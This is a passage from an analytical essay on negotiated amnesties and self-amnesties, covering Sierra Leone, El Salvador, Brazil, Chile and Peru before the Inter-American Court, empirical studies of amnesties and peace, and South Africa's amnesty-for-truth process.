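The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, reads the article more narrowly. In a war between states, an army may not punish captured enemy soldiers merely for fighting. A rebel in a civil war has no such protection, so his government can try him for treason, or for murder if he killed a soldier in battle. On the ICRC's reading, the article encourages governments to give rebels roughly the protection that foreign soldiers already have. That protection has never covered war crimes, so the ICRC holds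 that the amnesty should not cover them either.

The ICRC's study of customary law excludes war crimes suspects from the duty to grant amnesty. It relies partly on a Soviet statement, made when states adopted the article, that war criminals and people guilty of crimes against humanity could not use it to escape punishment. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights quotes this passage in *Massacres of El Mozote and Nearby Places v. El Salvador* (2012) and adopts the ICRC's interpretation. One delegation's statement is weak evidence of what every drafter intended. The comparison with foreign soldiers is a better argument because it explains why the drafters wanted the article.

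Acosta López thinks courts have given Article 6(5) too little weight. She counts only three cases in which the Inter-American Court has mentioned it and one in which the European Court of Human Rights has, though both have often ruled on amnesties. She also observes that the regional courts have applied the same limits to countries leaving a dictatorship and countries leaving a war. She wants lawyers to reconsider the duty to investigate, prosecute and punish in light of the article. Courts have neglected the article, as she says, but that does not show that it covers massacres. Their neglect is a better reason to be flexible about sentences and about which suspects to try first.

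Even the broad reading gives no special status to negotiated amnesties. The article addresses "the authorities in power" and does not require them to have reached an agreement with anyone. A government that had just destroyed its enemies could cite it to amnesty its own soldiers, since they too took part in the conflict. Any legal distinction between a peace settlement and a victor's self-amnesty therefore has to come from another source.

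The United Nations distinguishes amnesties by the crimes they cover. Under its 2012 guidance, which Mallinder quotes, mediators may not endorse amnesties for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes or gross human rights violations. According to the same guidance, parties may consider amnesties for rebellion and other political offences, and mediators often encourage them. This policy was already taking shape when the UN sent an envoy to Lomé.

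### Sierra Leone: a bargain that bound only some courts

The Revolutionary United Front (RUF) began its war against Sierra Leone's government in 1991 and became notorious for cutting off civilians' hands. In January 1999 the rebels fought their way into Freetown, the capital, and killed thousands of people. The elected president, Ahmad Tejan Kabbah, could not win the war. He depended on a West African force led by Nigeria, which wanted to bring its troops home.

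The agreement that he and the RUF's leader, Foday Sankoh, signed at Lomé on 7 July 1999 meets every part of the definition. The two sides were enemies, either could have walked away, and the amnesty was part of the text. It pardoned Sankoh, whom a court had sentenced to death for treason, and gave him the status of vice-president and control of a commission on the country's minerals. It also pardoned all other combatants and promised that the government would take no action against members of any of the armed groups for what they had done in pursuit of their aims since March 1991. Fighters did not have to confess or apply for amnesty. The agreement provided for a truth commission and a fund for war victims, but the amnesty did not depend on either.

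The UN's envoy, Francis Okelo, signed as a witness and added a handwritten note that the UN did not understand the pardon to cover genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes or other serious violations of humanitarian law. The government had therefore promised the RUF's fighters a pardon, but the UN, which might later help to set up a court, had warned them of its limits.

The peace lasted less than a year. In May 2000 the RUF took about 500 UN peacekeepers hostage, and Sankoh's bodyguards fired on a crowd of protesters outside his house. In June Kabbah, who had signed the amnesty, asked the UN to help try the RUF's leaders. The government and the UN set up the Special Court for Sierra Leone by treaty in 2002 to try those who bore the greatest responsibility for crimes committed since November 1996. Under its statute, an amnesty did not bar prosecution for crimes against humanity or war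 crimes.

Morris Kallon, an RUF commander, and Brima Kamara, one of the mutinous soldiers who had fought alongside the RUF, argued that the Lomé amnesty barred their trials. The court's Appeals Chamber rejected their argument in March 2004. It held that the RUF had no power to make treaties, so the Lomé agreement was not a treaty and created no obligations in international law. It also held that a state's amnesty cannot remove the jurisdiction of other states or of an international court over crimes that any state may prosecute.

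The judges thought that a rule against amnesties for such crimes was developing in international law but was not yet firm, so they did not hold that Sierra Leone had been forbidden to grant one. The amnesty therefore still applied in Sierra Leone's own courts, and most ordinary fighters never faced trial for what they did before July 1999. The Special Court convicted eight men in Freetown, including two leaders of a militia that had fought for the government, so it gave neither side the benefit of the pardon.

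In the invented example's terms, the people who granted the amnesty did not control *q*. Sierra Leone's truth commission thought this was dangerous. In its 2004 report, it declined to call the amnesty too great a concession for peace in the circumstances of 1999, and warned that the decision to disregard it would teach fighters elsewhere not to trust such promises. Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army in Uganda, had reason for such distrust. Uganda's president offered him an amnesty after the International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for his arrest, but the president had no power to withdraw the warrant. Kony never signed the final agreement in 2008. It is hard to know how much the warrant mattered, since he may have had other reasons to stay in the bush.

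The truth commission's warning is weaker for Sankoh and the commanders who went back to war, since they broke the agreement first, and stronger for the government's own militia leaders, who did not. But the amnesty did not bring a lasting peace, and the war ended in 2002 only after British troops and a much larger UN force had intervened. The people whose hands the rebels cut off had never agreed to the amnesty, and for some of them the Special Court's trials were the only criminal trials they would get.

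### El Salvador: an amnesty that the peace accords left out

El Salvador's civil war ended with a negotiated peace, but the amnesty that followed was not part of the agreement. The government of President Alfredo Cristiani and the guerrillas of the Farabundo Martí National Liberation Front (FMLN) negotiated with UN mediation from 1990 and signed a final accord on 16 January 1992. The accord did not mention amnesty, and in a section called "End to impunity" both sides accepted that the courts should punish serious abuses, whoever had committed them. They had also agreed to set up a truth commission and carry out its recommendations.

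A week later the Legislative Assembly passed a National Reconciliation Law. It granted amnesty for political crimes but excluded anyone the truth commission found responsible for grave acts of violence. The law was fairly close to what the parties had agreed, and it left the worst crimes open to prosecution.

The truth commission published its report on 15 March 1993. It attributed almost 85 per cent of the abuses in the testimony it received to the state, its paramilitary allies and the death squads, and about 5 per cent to the FMLN. It named senior officers and some guerrilla commanders. Five days later the Assembly passed the Law of General Amnesty for the Consolidation of Peace, which granted "full, absolute, and unconditional amnesty" and repealed the exception for people named by the commission. The law also ended all civil liability. It still excluded kidnapping, extortion and drug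 offences, but not massacres.

President Cristiani's party was the largest in the Assembly, and the FMLN, which first stood for election in 1994, had no seats there. The law also protected guerrilla commanders, so its terms were reciprocal. But one side of the war enacted it alone, and that side's army had by far the most to fear from the report. The law was much closer in origin to a self-amnesty than to a negotiated one.

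The amnesty quickly halted the El Mozote case. In December 1981 the army's Atlacatl Battalion and other units had killed about 1,000 people, many of them children, in and around the village of El Mozote. A survivor, Pedro Chicas Romero, filed a complaint in 1990. The authorities responded slowly and grudgingly. The government said the defence ministry's records showed no operation in the area. According to the Catholic archdiocese's legal aid office, the judge in charge admitted in 1992 that he had orders from above to delay the case. In September 1993, before prosecutors had charged any soldiers, the court applied the amnesty to everyone who had belonged to the battalion and closed the case.

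Salvadoran judges were reluctant to interfere with the amnesty. In May 1993 the Constitutional Chamber of the Supreme Court refused to review the law, calling it an "eminently political act". In 2000 it upheld the law but told judges not to apply it where it would prevent the protection of victims' fundamental rights. That ruling did not reopen the El Mozote case, which was still closed when it reached the Inter-American Court of Human Rights.

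That court had condemned several amnesties before 2012, but none of them came out of a negotiated end to a civil war. It therefore also considered whether Article 6(5) could justify the 1993 law and what the two sides had agreed. It found that the article could not justify the law, because it does not cover war crimes or crimes against humanity. It also concluded that the accord itself obliged the state to punish at least the grave violations that the truth commission had established, and that the purpose of the law was to defeat that part of the accord. The court held that the law had no legal effect where it blocked the investigation and punishment of grave human rights violations, but El Salvador could still leave rebellion unpunished.

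The court gave two independent grounds for rejecting the law, which covered crimes that cannot be amnestied and also broke the peace agreement. It did not settle what it would have done if the FMLN and the government had written the same amnesty into the accord. Its ruling on grave crimes is general enough to rule out that amnesty as well. Even so, the judges examined the terms of the agreement closely, which would have been unnecessary if only the law's scope mattered.

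El Salvador's Constitutional Chamber struck down the amnesty in July 2016, and a judge reopened the El Mozote case soon afterwards.

### Judge García-Sayán on peace and punishment

Diego García-Sayán, the Peruvian president of the Inter-American Court, wrote a separate opinion on the harder case of a peace that both sides had really negotiated. Four of the other six judges joined it, so a majority supported it, although it was not part of the judgment. The judgment came a week after Colombia's government and the FARC guerrillas opened peace talks, and the opinion often reads like advice to people in their position.

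García-Sayán accepted that war crimes and crimes against humanity cannot simply go unpunished or be forgotten. But he argued that states also have a duty to end wars and prevent further killing. He wrote that no right or duty in this area is absolute, and that a state that cannot meet all of them at once may weigh them against each other, as long as satisfying one does not disproportionately damage the others.

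He then divided the state's duty into investigating the facts, identifying who was responsible, and imposing punishments in proportion to the crimes. If punishment proves difficult, the state must still do the other two without delay. It may deal first with the gravest crimes, distinguish commanders from the people who carried out their orders, and consider reduced, alternative or suspended sentences for those who admit responsibility and tell what they know. He regarded truth, justice and reparation as dependent on one another, so a state could not hide the facts and give victims money instead.

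This resembles the guaranteed short sentence in the invented example, where the general gets enough certainty to give up power and his victims get a finding of guilt and an account of what happened. Mallinder reads the opinion and two European cases as a sign that human rights courts might accept negotiated amnesties even for serious violations, if the amnesty is part of a wider peace process and its beneficiaries face some form of sanction.

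García-Sayán does not say how much weight to give each consideration. A judge who cares most about the record may accept a suspended sentence for a man who organised a massacre, while one who cares about punishment may see it as impunity. García-Sayán also assumes that the parties are negotiating in good faith for peace, but two armies that both want light sentences could cite his opinion to justify them. The main protection against this is his insistence on investigating and naming the guilty, which he does not allow the parties to bargain away.

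### Do negotiated amnesties make peace last?

The case for tolerating these deals depends on whether they work. Amnesty is certainly a normal part of peacemaking. In her 2018 study, Mallinder found that over 49 per cent of comprehensive peace agreements since 1990 provided for amnesty, while 15 per cent provided for trials before national or international courts. She identified 115 amnesties that fulfilled promises made in peace agreements, and 23 promises that were apparently never kept.

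In the same data, 56 per cent of the amnesties that resulted from peace agreements were unconditional, a much higher share than among conflict-related amnesties as a whole. Of the 70 amnesties that carried out comprehensive agreements, 24 (34 per cent) covered international crimes, compared with 13 per cent of wartime amnesties with no talks in view and 46 per cent of those that, like El Salvador's, came after an agreement that had not mentioned amnesty. The figures for scope have changed between editions, so the comparison between periods is more reliable than the exact percentages. She attributes the strict wartime terms and the generous later ones partly to governments not wanting to look weak while they are still fighting.

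Her data describe amnesties but don't measure their results. In *Examining the Use of Amnesties and Pardons*, Reiter assessed the results of 236 amnesties that governments used in internal conflicts from 1970 onwards. He sorted them by purpose and judged from case histories whether each type had helped. Most had no demonstrable effect on peace. Of 28 amnesties meant to tempt fighters to surrender, only four produced large surrenders. Amnesties that formed part of a peace process did much better, and Reiter credits them with helping to start talks, secure agreements and make peace last.

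He also found no case in which war restarted after a government granted a general post-conflict reconciliation amnesty. This finding is weaker than it sounds, because governments that grant such amnesties have usually already won or settled the war. The category even includes Chile's 1978 self-amnesty.

In *Deals with the Devil?*, Dancy (2018) used statistical models of amnesties from internal wars since 1946 to test whether fighting stopped within two years of an amnesty and whether it later resumed. According to Mallinder's account, Dancy's data contain 297 amnesties, 77 of which cover serious human rights violations. Amnesties that governments offered during a war without negotiations did not make an end to the war more likely. Amnesties that accompanied a formal peace agreement reduced the risk of renewed war, but not if they covered atrocities.

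This last result is the best evidence that a peace deal does not need to excuse atrocities, but it depends on how Dancy classified the laws. He counted an amnesty as covering serious violations if it did so explicitly, was a blanket amnesty, made no exception for international crimes, or was drafted so vaguely that people could escape prosecution. The category therefore includes many careless and hurried laws. Wars with widespread atrocities may also be harder to end for reasons unrelated to the amnesty. Sierra Leone fits his finding, but the RUF's return to war had as much to do with diamonds and a weak UN force as with the wording of the pardon.

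Other studies disagree about the details. Daniels, whose work includes *How and When Amnesty during Conflict Affects Conflict Termination*, studied amnesties that covered rebel leaders and reported in 2016 that generous offers can reduce fighting even during a war, though she too found larger effects during negotiations. Melander found in 2009 that amnesty promises helped peace agreements survive their first two years, but only under authoritarian governments. An early World Bank study by Lie, Binningsbø and Gates associated amnesty with shorter periods of peace, though they called their results preliminary. Mallinder, who reviews all of these studies, points out that the researchers counted different things. Reiter included pardons granted after conviction, Dancy included offers that governments may never have carried out, and Melander counted promises whether or not anyone kept them.

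Of the four features that might predict a lasting peace, timing and origin have the most support, but the studies cannot really separate their effects. Amnesties in peace agreements do better than those a government announces in the middle of a war. This could be because the bargain makes the promise believable, as in the invented example, or because both sides had already decided to stop fighting. Scope has the next most support, from one large study. There is very little evidence on conditions, because the studies that record them usually only label each amnesty conditional or unconditional.

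The effects of amnesties are hard to measure because governments do not grant them at random. Parties that are tired of fighting are more likely to negotiate, agree an amnesty and keep the peace, so their exhaustion may explain a peace that seems to result from the amnesty. Dancy's models try to correct for this selection, but they can only use recorded data, and nobody records how much a commander fears prison. Studies that include only enacted amnesties also miss some of the peace deals that collapsed. Mallinder found that when governments did not carry out a promised amnesty, the usual reason was renewed violence or a political dispute over the law.

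A single entry for an amnesty can be misleading. In El Salvador, the fighting ended fourteen months before the 1993 amnesty law, under an accord that promised trials. Because the war never resumed, a simple comparison would still count the law as an amnesty followed by lasting peace. Sierra Leone's pardon would count as a failure because the war restarted within a year, although the pardon still covered most fighters when the war ended.

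None of these studies measures what the victims lost. Dancy and several co-authors found that, in new democracies, prosecutions improved protection against physical abuse by the state and amnesties improved civil and political rights. These findings concern the years after a transition, not the choice a general makes before one. Researchers cannot yet tell from the data whether requiring perpetrators to confess makes a peace more durable or only harder to sign.

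## How the Inter-American Court moved from who grants an amnesty to what it covers

A negotiated amnesty may do more for peace than a self-amnesty, but the Inter-American Court of Human Rights no longer lets that difference decide whether an amnesty for grave crimes is valid. It reached this position in cases against Peru in 2001, Chile in 2006 and Brazil in 2010. The Peruvian judgment already contained both a narrow rule against self-amnesties and a wider rule against amnesties for grave crimes, and in the later cases the judges came to rely on the wider one.

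### Two rules in one judgment

In paragraph 41 of its Barrios Altos judgment, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights rejected amnesties, time limits on prosecution and similar measures meant to prevent the investigation and punishment of serious human rights violations, such as torture, extrajudicial execution and forced disappearance. These acts violate rights that a state may not suspend even in an emergency. This rule, the scope test, applies whoever made the law, so it covers an elected parliament that amnesties torturers as well as a junta that does so.

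In paragraphs 43 and 44, the court held that self-amnesty laws leave victims defenceless and perpetuate impunity, that they are "manifestly incompatible" with the American Convention, and that they therefore "lack legal effect". On this wording, only self-amnesties lack legal effect. A government with a negotiated amnesty could have accepted paragraph 41 and still argued that its law remained in force until its own parliament repealed it.

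The English version of paragraph 41 misleadingly implies that no amnesty could ever be lawful. It describes "all amnesty provisions" as inadmissible "because" they are intended to prevent punishment. The Spanish text is the authentic one, and Judge Cançado Trindade, in his separate opinion, translated the passage as condemning amnesty provisions "which are meant to obstruct" the investigation of grave violations. The court's later English versions also have this narrower sense. The rule therefore never prohibited an amnesty for rebellion.

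No one defended the amnesty laws in court, because Peru had admitted its responsibility and wanted to be rid of them. The court heard the parties on 14 March 2001 and gave judgment the same day. Cançado Trindade wrote that he had had a "quite brief couple of hours" for his opinion. The court later held Chile and Brazil to a rule it had written quickly and without hearing anyone argue for an amnesty.

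Cançado Trindade's own argument was mainly about self-amnesties. In 1986 the court had defined a "law" that may restrict rights as one that is general, tied to the general welfare, and passed by a democratically elected legislature under the constitutional procedure. He argued that a self-amnesty fails this definition and so is not a law for the purposes of human rights. Part of this argument depends on who makes the law, and an amnesty passed by a freely elected parliament would meet at least that requirement.

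### What "lack legal effect" meant

An international court normally finds that a state has broken a treaty and leaves the state to change its own law. *The Prohibition of Amnesties by the Inter-American Court of Human Rights* (Binder, 2011) explains that in Barrios Altos the judges declared that Peru's amnesty laws had no effect, which made a Peruvian repeal unnecessary. In doing so, they acted much like a national constitutional court. Binder cites the Italian jurist Antonio Cassese, who thought that no international court had done this before. In *La Cantuta v. Peru* (2006), the court added that the laws had never been able to have effects and never would be.

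An accused officer can claim the benefit of the most lenient law if an amnesty was valid until its repeal, as Ítalo Luder warned in Argentina in 1983, but not if the amnesty was void from the start. Argentina's Supreme Court accepted this reasoning in 2005, when it upheld the annulment of the Full Stop law and its companion. The officers could rely neither on the ban on harsher retroactive laws nor on the earlier closure of their cases.

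Peruvian courts applied the amnesty laws from 1995 to 2001, so the idea that the laws never had effect is partly a fiction. The Inter-American Court dealt with this in La Cantuta by treating families whose cases the laws had blocked in those years as entitled to compensation and psychological support.

Peru's new government accepted the ruling, but in talks on reparations its negotiators insisted that the judgment applied only to the Barrios Altos massacre. The Inter-American Commission, which investigates complaints and brings cases to the court, asked the judges to settle the point. In September, in the Inter-American Court of Human Rights' *Barrios Altos Case* (2001), the judges held that passing a law manifestly incompatible with the Convention is itself a violation. The ruling therefore applied to every case that the two amnesty laws blocked. Peru's own ombudsman had reached the same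 conclusion.

Binder thinks the court's power to do this has a weak basis in the Convention. Article 2 obliges states to adopt whatever measures their treaty duties require, which suggests that changing the law is the state's job. The court has also cited the rule that a state may not use its domestic law as an excuse for breaking a treaty, but she points out that this rule makes the state responsible for the breach without cancelling the domestic law.

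She also notes that the judges have used the power selectively. They told Chile to amend a constitutional clause that had allowed the censorship of a film, and they gave Guatemala a similar instruction about a death penalty provision. They declared laws void only where the laws shielded people from punishment for the gravest crimes. So although paragraph 44 refers to self-amnesties, the nature of the crimes explains the sanction better than the identity of the legislators does.

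### From the author of the law to its purpose

*Almonacid Arellano v. Chile* (2006) concerned a Communist teacher whom police shot in September 1973, days after General Augusto Pinochet's coup. In 1978 the military government issued an amnesty decree that protected its own agents and blocked a prosecution. The judges accepted that the decree was essentially a self-amnesty and could have rejected it on that basis. In paragraph 120, however, they said they were concerned less with how the decree was adopted, or by whom, than with its purpose (*ratio legis*), which was to leave grave crimes unpunished.

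This did not change the outcome for Chile, since its decree failed on either approach, but it gave the judges a reason to reject an amnesty regardless of who granted it.

A test of purpose differs slightly from a test of scope. In the formula that the court used for Chile and repeated for Brazil, the purpose was to leave unpunished crimes "committed by the military regime", so it still mattered whose crimes they were. Judges also rarely have direct evidence of what legislators wanted, and amnesty laws are presented as serving peace or reconciliation, so judges usually have to infer the purpose from the result. If a law covers disappearances and stops the investigation of them, a judge will probably conclude that it was meant to, and the two tests then give the same answer.

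Argentina's Supreme Court had already made the same move in 2005. An elected Congress had passed the Full Stop law, so the government had an obvious way to distinguish it from Fujimori's amnesty. The judges conceded that one could find such distinctions but called them "purely anecdotal".

The Almonacid judgment also gave national judges a duty that lawyers call conventionality control. They must refuse to apply a domestic law that conflicts with the American Convention, as the Inter-American Court interprets it, without waiting for that court to rule on the law. Chilean courts had been setting the decree aside in some cases since 1998, but the Inter-American Court did not think this was enough, because judges can change their minds. Binder observes that the duty is awkward in countries where only one court may strike down legislation, and that the Inter-American Court has not explained what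 a lower judge there should do.

### Brazil's amnesty of 1979

*Gomes Lund v. Brazil* (2010) was the Inter-American Court of Human Rights' first contested case about an amnesty whose defenders called it a pact between opponents. It concerned a small Communist guerrilla force in the Araguaia region of the Amazon. Between 1972 and 1974 the army made 62 guerrillas and local peasants disappear there, about half of everyone who disappeared for political reasons under the dictatorship. By 2010 investigators had identified the remains of only two. Brazil admitted the disappearances and defended only the amnesty.

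Brazil's Law 6.683 of 28 August 1979 granted amnesty for political crimes committed since September 1961 and for crimes "of any nature" related to them. It does not mention agents who tortured or killed prisoners, but officials and courts protected them by treating their crimes as related to their victims' political crimes. The law excluded people convicted of terrorism, assault, kidnapping and personal attacks. This exclusion looked neutral but affected only one side, because the courts had convicted guerrillas of such crimes but not the agents who tortured them.

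The Brazilian bar association asked the Supreme Court to rule that the amnesty did not cover state agents. The court refused by seven votes to two on 29 April 2010. Eros Grau, who wrote the leading opinion, reasoned that the law recorded a political agreement that had allowed Brazil to move from military to civilian rule. In his view, judges therefore had to read it in the context of 1979, and only the legislature could change it. He also held that the amnesty had become part of the constitutional order under the 1988 constitution. But he acknowledged that in 1979 all were absolved, "some absolving themselves".

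There is real evidence for the pact. Supporters of a public campaign for amnesty, which began years before the law, wanted prisoners released and exiles brought home, and the law largely achieved this. Brazil told the Inter-American Court that a public debate had preceded the law, that it was meant from the outset for both sides, and that judges had not applied the exclusion. Some members of Congress also voted against the government's wishes, and an amendment to widen the amnesty, which the opposition supported, failed by only five votes, 206 to 201.

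The families' lawyers answered that the law did not result from a balanced negotiation. They said it would "deform history" to claim that the victims of the repression had consented to an amnesty for its agents. The make-up of Congress supports their argument. In 1977 the military president, Ernesto Geisel, had closed Congress for two weeks and decreed that electoral colleges, not voters, would choose a third of the senators. The government's party had a majority, and the opposition party existed under rules that the military had written. The army had wiped out the Araguaia guerrillas by 1974, so they could not have agreed to the amnesty.

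Brazil's opposition could have refused the terms, as a party to a negotiated amnesty must be able to do, but then the prisoners would have stayed in prison and the torturers would have remained safe for as long as the military ruled. The opposition certainly wanted an amnesty, but there is much less reason to think it freely agreed to one for torturers. The case for calling that part of the law a self-amnesty seems stronger than the case for calling it a pact. Reasonable historians could disagree, and a judge applying the grantor test would have to choose between their accounts.

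In paragraph 175 of its judgment, the Inter-American Court noted that the parties disagreed about whether the law was an amnesty, a self-amnesty or a political agreement. It did not choose between these descriptions, and held that the ban on amnesties for serious violations "is not limited to" self-amnesties. The Court found that the law conflicted with the Convention because of its effect on the rights of victims' relatives to a hearing and to judicial protection, not because of a formal matter such as its origin. It declared that the amnesty had no legal effect where it blocked the investigation and punishment of grave crimes, seven months after the Brazilian judges had upheld it because of how it came about.

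To support this rule, the court reviewed decisions of UN bodies, the European and African human rights systems, and high courts in Argentina, Chile, Peru, Uruguay and Colombia, and concluded that its position was "unanimously established in international law". This was an overstatement, because the judges counted the Special Court for Sierra Leone among their supporters, although its 2004 ruling on the Lomé amnesty had stopped short of finding a firm rule.

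The court also had a narrower argument that did not require it to reject the amnesty. A disappearance continues until someone finds the victim or establishes what happened to him, and the law covered only crimes committed up to 15 August 1979. Sixty of the victims were still missing in 2010, so the crimes against them had continued past the cutoff date. Chile's Supreme Court had used the same reasoning in 2004 against the decree of 1978. The argument does not help the family of someone whom soldiers shot without hiding the body.

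Brazilian judges have since become more divided. According to Völkerrechtsblog's *Amnesty or Accountability*, lower federal courts increasingly rely on Inter-American standards. In 2019 a federal appeal court allowed the prosecution of Antônio Waneir Pinheiro Lima, a former army sergeant accused of raping a prisoner at a secret detention centre in Petrópolis. The Supreme Court agreed in 2025 to consider whether the amnesty covers the hiding of bodies, a crime that also continues over time. It could decide that question under Brazilian law alone, but *Amnesty or Accountability* warns that avoiding the conflict with the Convention would risk prolonging a pattern of partial compliance.

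### Should it matter that voters approved?

The scope test lets judges avoid arguing over an amnesty's history, but it treats very different laws alike. Binder (2024), in *The Inter-American Human Rights System's/ICCAL's Impact on Transitions to Democracy*, distinguishes the near self-amnesties of Peru and Chile from Uruguay's amnesty, which the political parties negotiated with the armed forces, Parliament passed, and voters upheld in 1989 and 2009. She considers self-amnesties the most problematic, but says that all these amnesties result in impunity. The Inter-American Court rejected Uruguay's amnesty in *Gelman v. Uruguay* (2011) despite both votes.

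The Argentine constitutional lawyer Roberto Gargarella objected to that judgment in a 2013 paper, *No Place for Popular Sovereignty?* He argues that the more openly a society has debated a law, and the more widely people have taken part in deciding it, the more respect a court should give it. People who believe in human rights can still disagree about what those rights require after a dictatorship, and it is not obvious why a few judges abroad should settle that disagreement for a country that has argued about it for twenty years. He also denies that a society has to imprison offenders to condemn what they did.

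The usual reply is that these rights do not belong to the majority. A mother whose son disappeared has her own right to take the case to a judge, and other people cannot vote it away, however fair the vote. The UN's working group on disappearances, which the Inter-American Court cited in the Brazilian case, takes the same view of amnesties approved by referendum. An appeal to democracy can also count against an amnesty. Brazil's Congress passed its amnesty under military rule, whereas elected governments ratified the American Convention in 1992 and accepted the court's jurisdiction in 1998.

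This reply works well against an amnesty that closes the courts to victims, but it is weaker on punishment. Article 8 of the Convention gives people a right to a hearing before an independent judge, and Article 25 a right to an effective remedy. Neither mentions punishing offenders. Since its first judgments, the court has derived that duty from the state's general obligation to guarantee rights. Someone can therefore agree that no majority may cancel a victim's rights and still think that voters may choose a lighter sentence, provided that there is an investigation and the victim gets a hearing. Judge García-Sayán left room for something similar in El Mozote, though he was considering peace negotiations, not referendums.

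Pérez-León-Acevedo (2020), in *The control of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights over amnesty laws*, defends part of the court's record but asks for more restraint. He finds that its concern for victims matches the practice of other international bodies, but that no other human rights court exercises as much control over amnesties. The European Court of Human Rights leaves governments some latitude in how they apply its convention, while the Inter-American Court has not. He thinks the Inter-American Court has arguably begun to moderate its approach, and he welcomes this for the sake of democratic legitimacy.

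The evidence that the Inter-American Court has moderated its position is mixed. When a Peruvian president pardoned Fujimori in 2017, the court let Peru's judges review the pardon first, and they annulled it in October 2018. But it ordered Guatemala to stop work on an amnesty bill in 2019, and Peru to do the same in 2025, although both bills came from elected legislatures. The court seems willing to let national judges go first when they may well reach the result it wants, and much less willing to wait for a parliament that is heading toward the opposite result.

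A possible compromise would be for the court to decide whether an amnesty breaks the Convention by what it covers, and to choose the remedy by who granted it. The court could declare a junta's decree void, but tell an elected parliament to amend its law, as it told Chile to amend its constitution. But victims would then have to wait for the parliament to act. Brazil's Congress has not changed the 1979 amnesty law since the Gomes Lund judgment, and many of the people who could have given evidence or stood trial are now dead.

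### Protest and polarization after the judgments

Critics also accuse the court of endangering peace. Maekawa and colleagues tested this using the court's judgments from 2003 to 2019 and case studies of Peru and El Salvador. They looked at protests against governments and at political polarization, which they treat as early signs of civil conflict. They found that judgments against amnesty laws do not necessarily undermine peace or reconciliation directly. But they think the long-term polarization that follows could destabilize a society, and that the court should address that risk.

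The finding about direct effects is reassuring, but it does not test the bargaining argument for amnesty. The court ruled 28 years after Chile's amnesty, 31 years after Brazil's and 19 years after El Salvador's. By then the armies had long been out of power, and the old commanders had little left to bargain with. A country may avoid violence after such a ruling even if a ban on amnesty at the time of the transition would have kept a general in power.

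The warning about polarization is also hard to interpret. Peru and El Salvador were bitterly divided before the court ruled on their amnesties, and their politicians had many other things to quarrel about. Protest counts are ambiguous too, because they include both relatives of the disappeared demanding trials and veterans trying to prevent them.

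## South Africa's exchange of amnesty for truth

South Africa's 1995 amnesty covered murder and torture, so it would fail the scope test that the Inter-American Court of Human Rights now applies. Its defenders point out that each applicant had to give a full account of his crime, and that a committee of lawyers could turn him down. South Africa adopted these conditions only after its white rulers had tried to excuse their own agents on much easier terms.

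### De Klerk's indemnity

The National Party had governed since 1948 under apartheid, a system of racial segregation that denied the black majority the vote. In 1990 President F. W. de Klerk legalised the African National Congress (ANC), the largest liberation movement, and began to negotiate with its leader, Nelson Mandela. The government granted the first indemnities to its opponents, because exiles could not come home to negotiate if they faced arrest. *SA police denied indemnity for apartheid misdeeds* (Pope, 1995) reports that more than 8,000 ANC militants obtained amnesty during the talks and had to state their offences.

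In 1992 de Klerk's government proposed to protect its own soldiers and policemen as well. In a statement reproduced by SARDC, a southern African research centre, the ANC called this "akin to a criminal pardoning his crimes", which is the old objection to judging one's own case. Parliament, where the black majority had no seats, defeated the bill on 21 October. De Klerk then took it to the President's Council, a 60-member body that could break parliamentary deadlocks, and the council let him sign it. According to Peace Accords Matrix's *Amnesty*, part of a database on how governments carry out peace agreements, the council also recommended that beneficiaries be required to disclose their crimes, but this advice was not binding.

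The Further Indemnity Act provided for total secrecy about the acts for which people sought indemnity, according to the broadcaster SABC's online list of apartheid-era laws. It also freed political prisoners who had remained in jail because earlier definitions excluded them, according to Peace Accords Matrix's *Prisoner Release*. The government could therefore present the law as reciprocal, much as Brazil's generals had presented their 1979 amnesty.

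Few members of the security forces applied for indemnity at first, possibly because they expected a general amnesty. Thousands applied days before the April 1994 election, when it became clear that no general amnesty was coming. An application covering 3,500 policemen included Adriaan Vlok, the former minister in charge of the police, and Magnus Malan, the former defence minister. The new justice minister, Dullah Omar, discovered the indemnities only in January 1995. He had a personal reason to be outraged, because state agents had once tried to kill him by swapping his heart pills for poison.

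On 18 January the Cabinet decided that nobody had acquired indemnity in this way. The law required applicants to specify their offences, and the policemen's collective application specified none. The secrecy in the 1992 act therefore kept crimes from the public but not from the state. A self-amnesty that required so little could probably have succeeded if its beneficiaries had applied earlier, but by 1995 their opponents controlled the ministry that held the paperwork.

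Whether the ANC had privately agreed to something more generous is still in dispute. The Namibian's *Declassified document shows ANC were favourable to offering indemnity to apartheid-era crimes* quotes the minutes of de Klerk's last Cabinet meeting, which officials declassified in February 2026. According to the minutes, he told his ministers two days before the election that the ANC's leaders were "at this stage" positive about indemnity. This is one side's account of the talks and mentions no terms, so it is weak evidence of a secret deal, but it does show what de Klerk's ministers believed as they left office.

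### From a promise to a law

During the constitutional negotiations, the government wanted a blanket amnesty, and most other parties wanted to link amnesty to a truth commission. They reached a compromise only after finishing the rest of the interim Constitution of 1993, and added it as a closing text. It provided that "amnesty shall be granted" for acts associated with political objectives in the conflicts of the past, and left the next Parliament to decide the criteria and procedures. The old government secured a promise of amnesty, but its opponents, who expected to win the election, would write the conditions.

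The parties also agreed, according to the Truth and Reconciliation Commission's *TRC Final Report*, that acts carried out under apartheid law would not count as illegal for that reason alone. An official who had enforced the segregation laws or removed families from their homes as the law provided therefore needed no amnesty, while a policeman who had murdered a prisoner did. Much of apartheid's harm was lawful at the time, so the amnesty process dealt with only part of the country's illegitimate legalization.

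The bill went to Parliament in November 1994. The justice committee held extensive public hearings, whereas the Peruvian Congress passed its amnesty overnight. The ANC and the National Party, which then shared power in a government of national unity, had agreed in Cabinet that applicants would testify behind closed doors. Human rights organisations fought this and won a rule that amnesty hearings should normally be public. The Freedom Front, a right-wing Afrikaner party, voted against the bill because the cut-off date left some of the party's supporters open to prosecution. The Inkatha Freedom Party (IFP), the ANC's main black rival, abstained because it feared the process would not be even-handed. President Mandela signed the Promotion of National Unity and Reconciliation Act 34 of 1995 on 19 July.

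### How an application worked

Only individuals could apply, so neither the police nor the ANC could obtain amnesty as an organisation. Each applicant filled in a form under oath. The crime had to have been committed between March 1960, when police killed demonstrators at Sharpeville, and a cut-off date that the government eventually moved to 10 May 1994, the day of Mandela's inauguration. The final deadline for applications was 30 September 1997, and the Amnesty Committee refused to consider late ones.

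Applicants also had to belong to one of the sides in the conflict. The *Promotion of National Unity and Reconciliation Act* (Office of the President, 1995) admitted members and supporters of known political organisations and liberation movements, as well as state employees who had acted within the scope of their duties and their express or implied authority. People who had reasonable grounds to believe they had such authority could also qualify.

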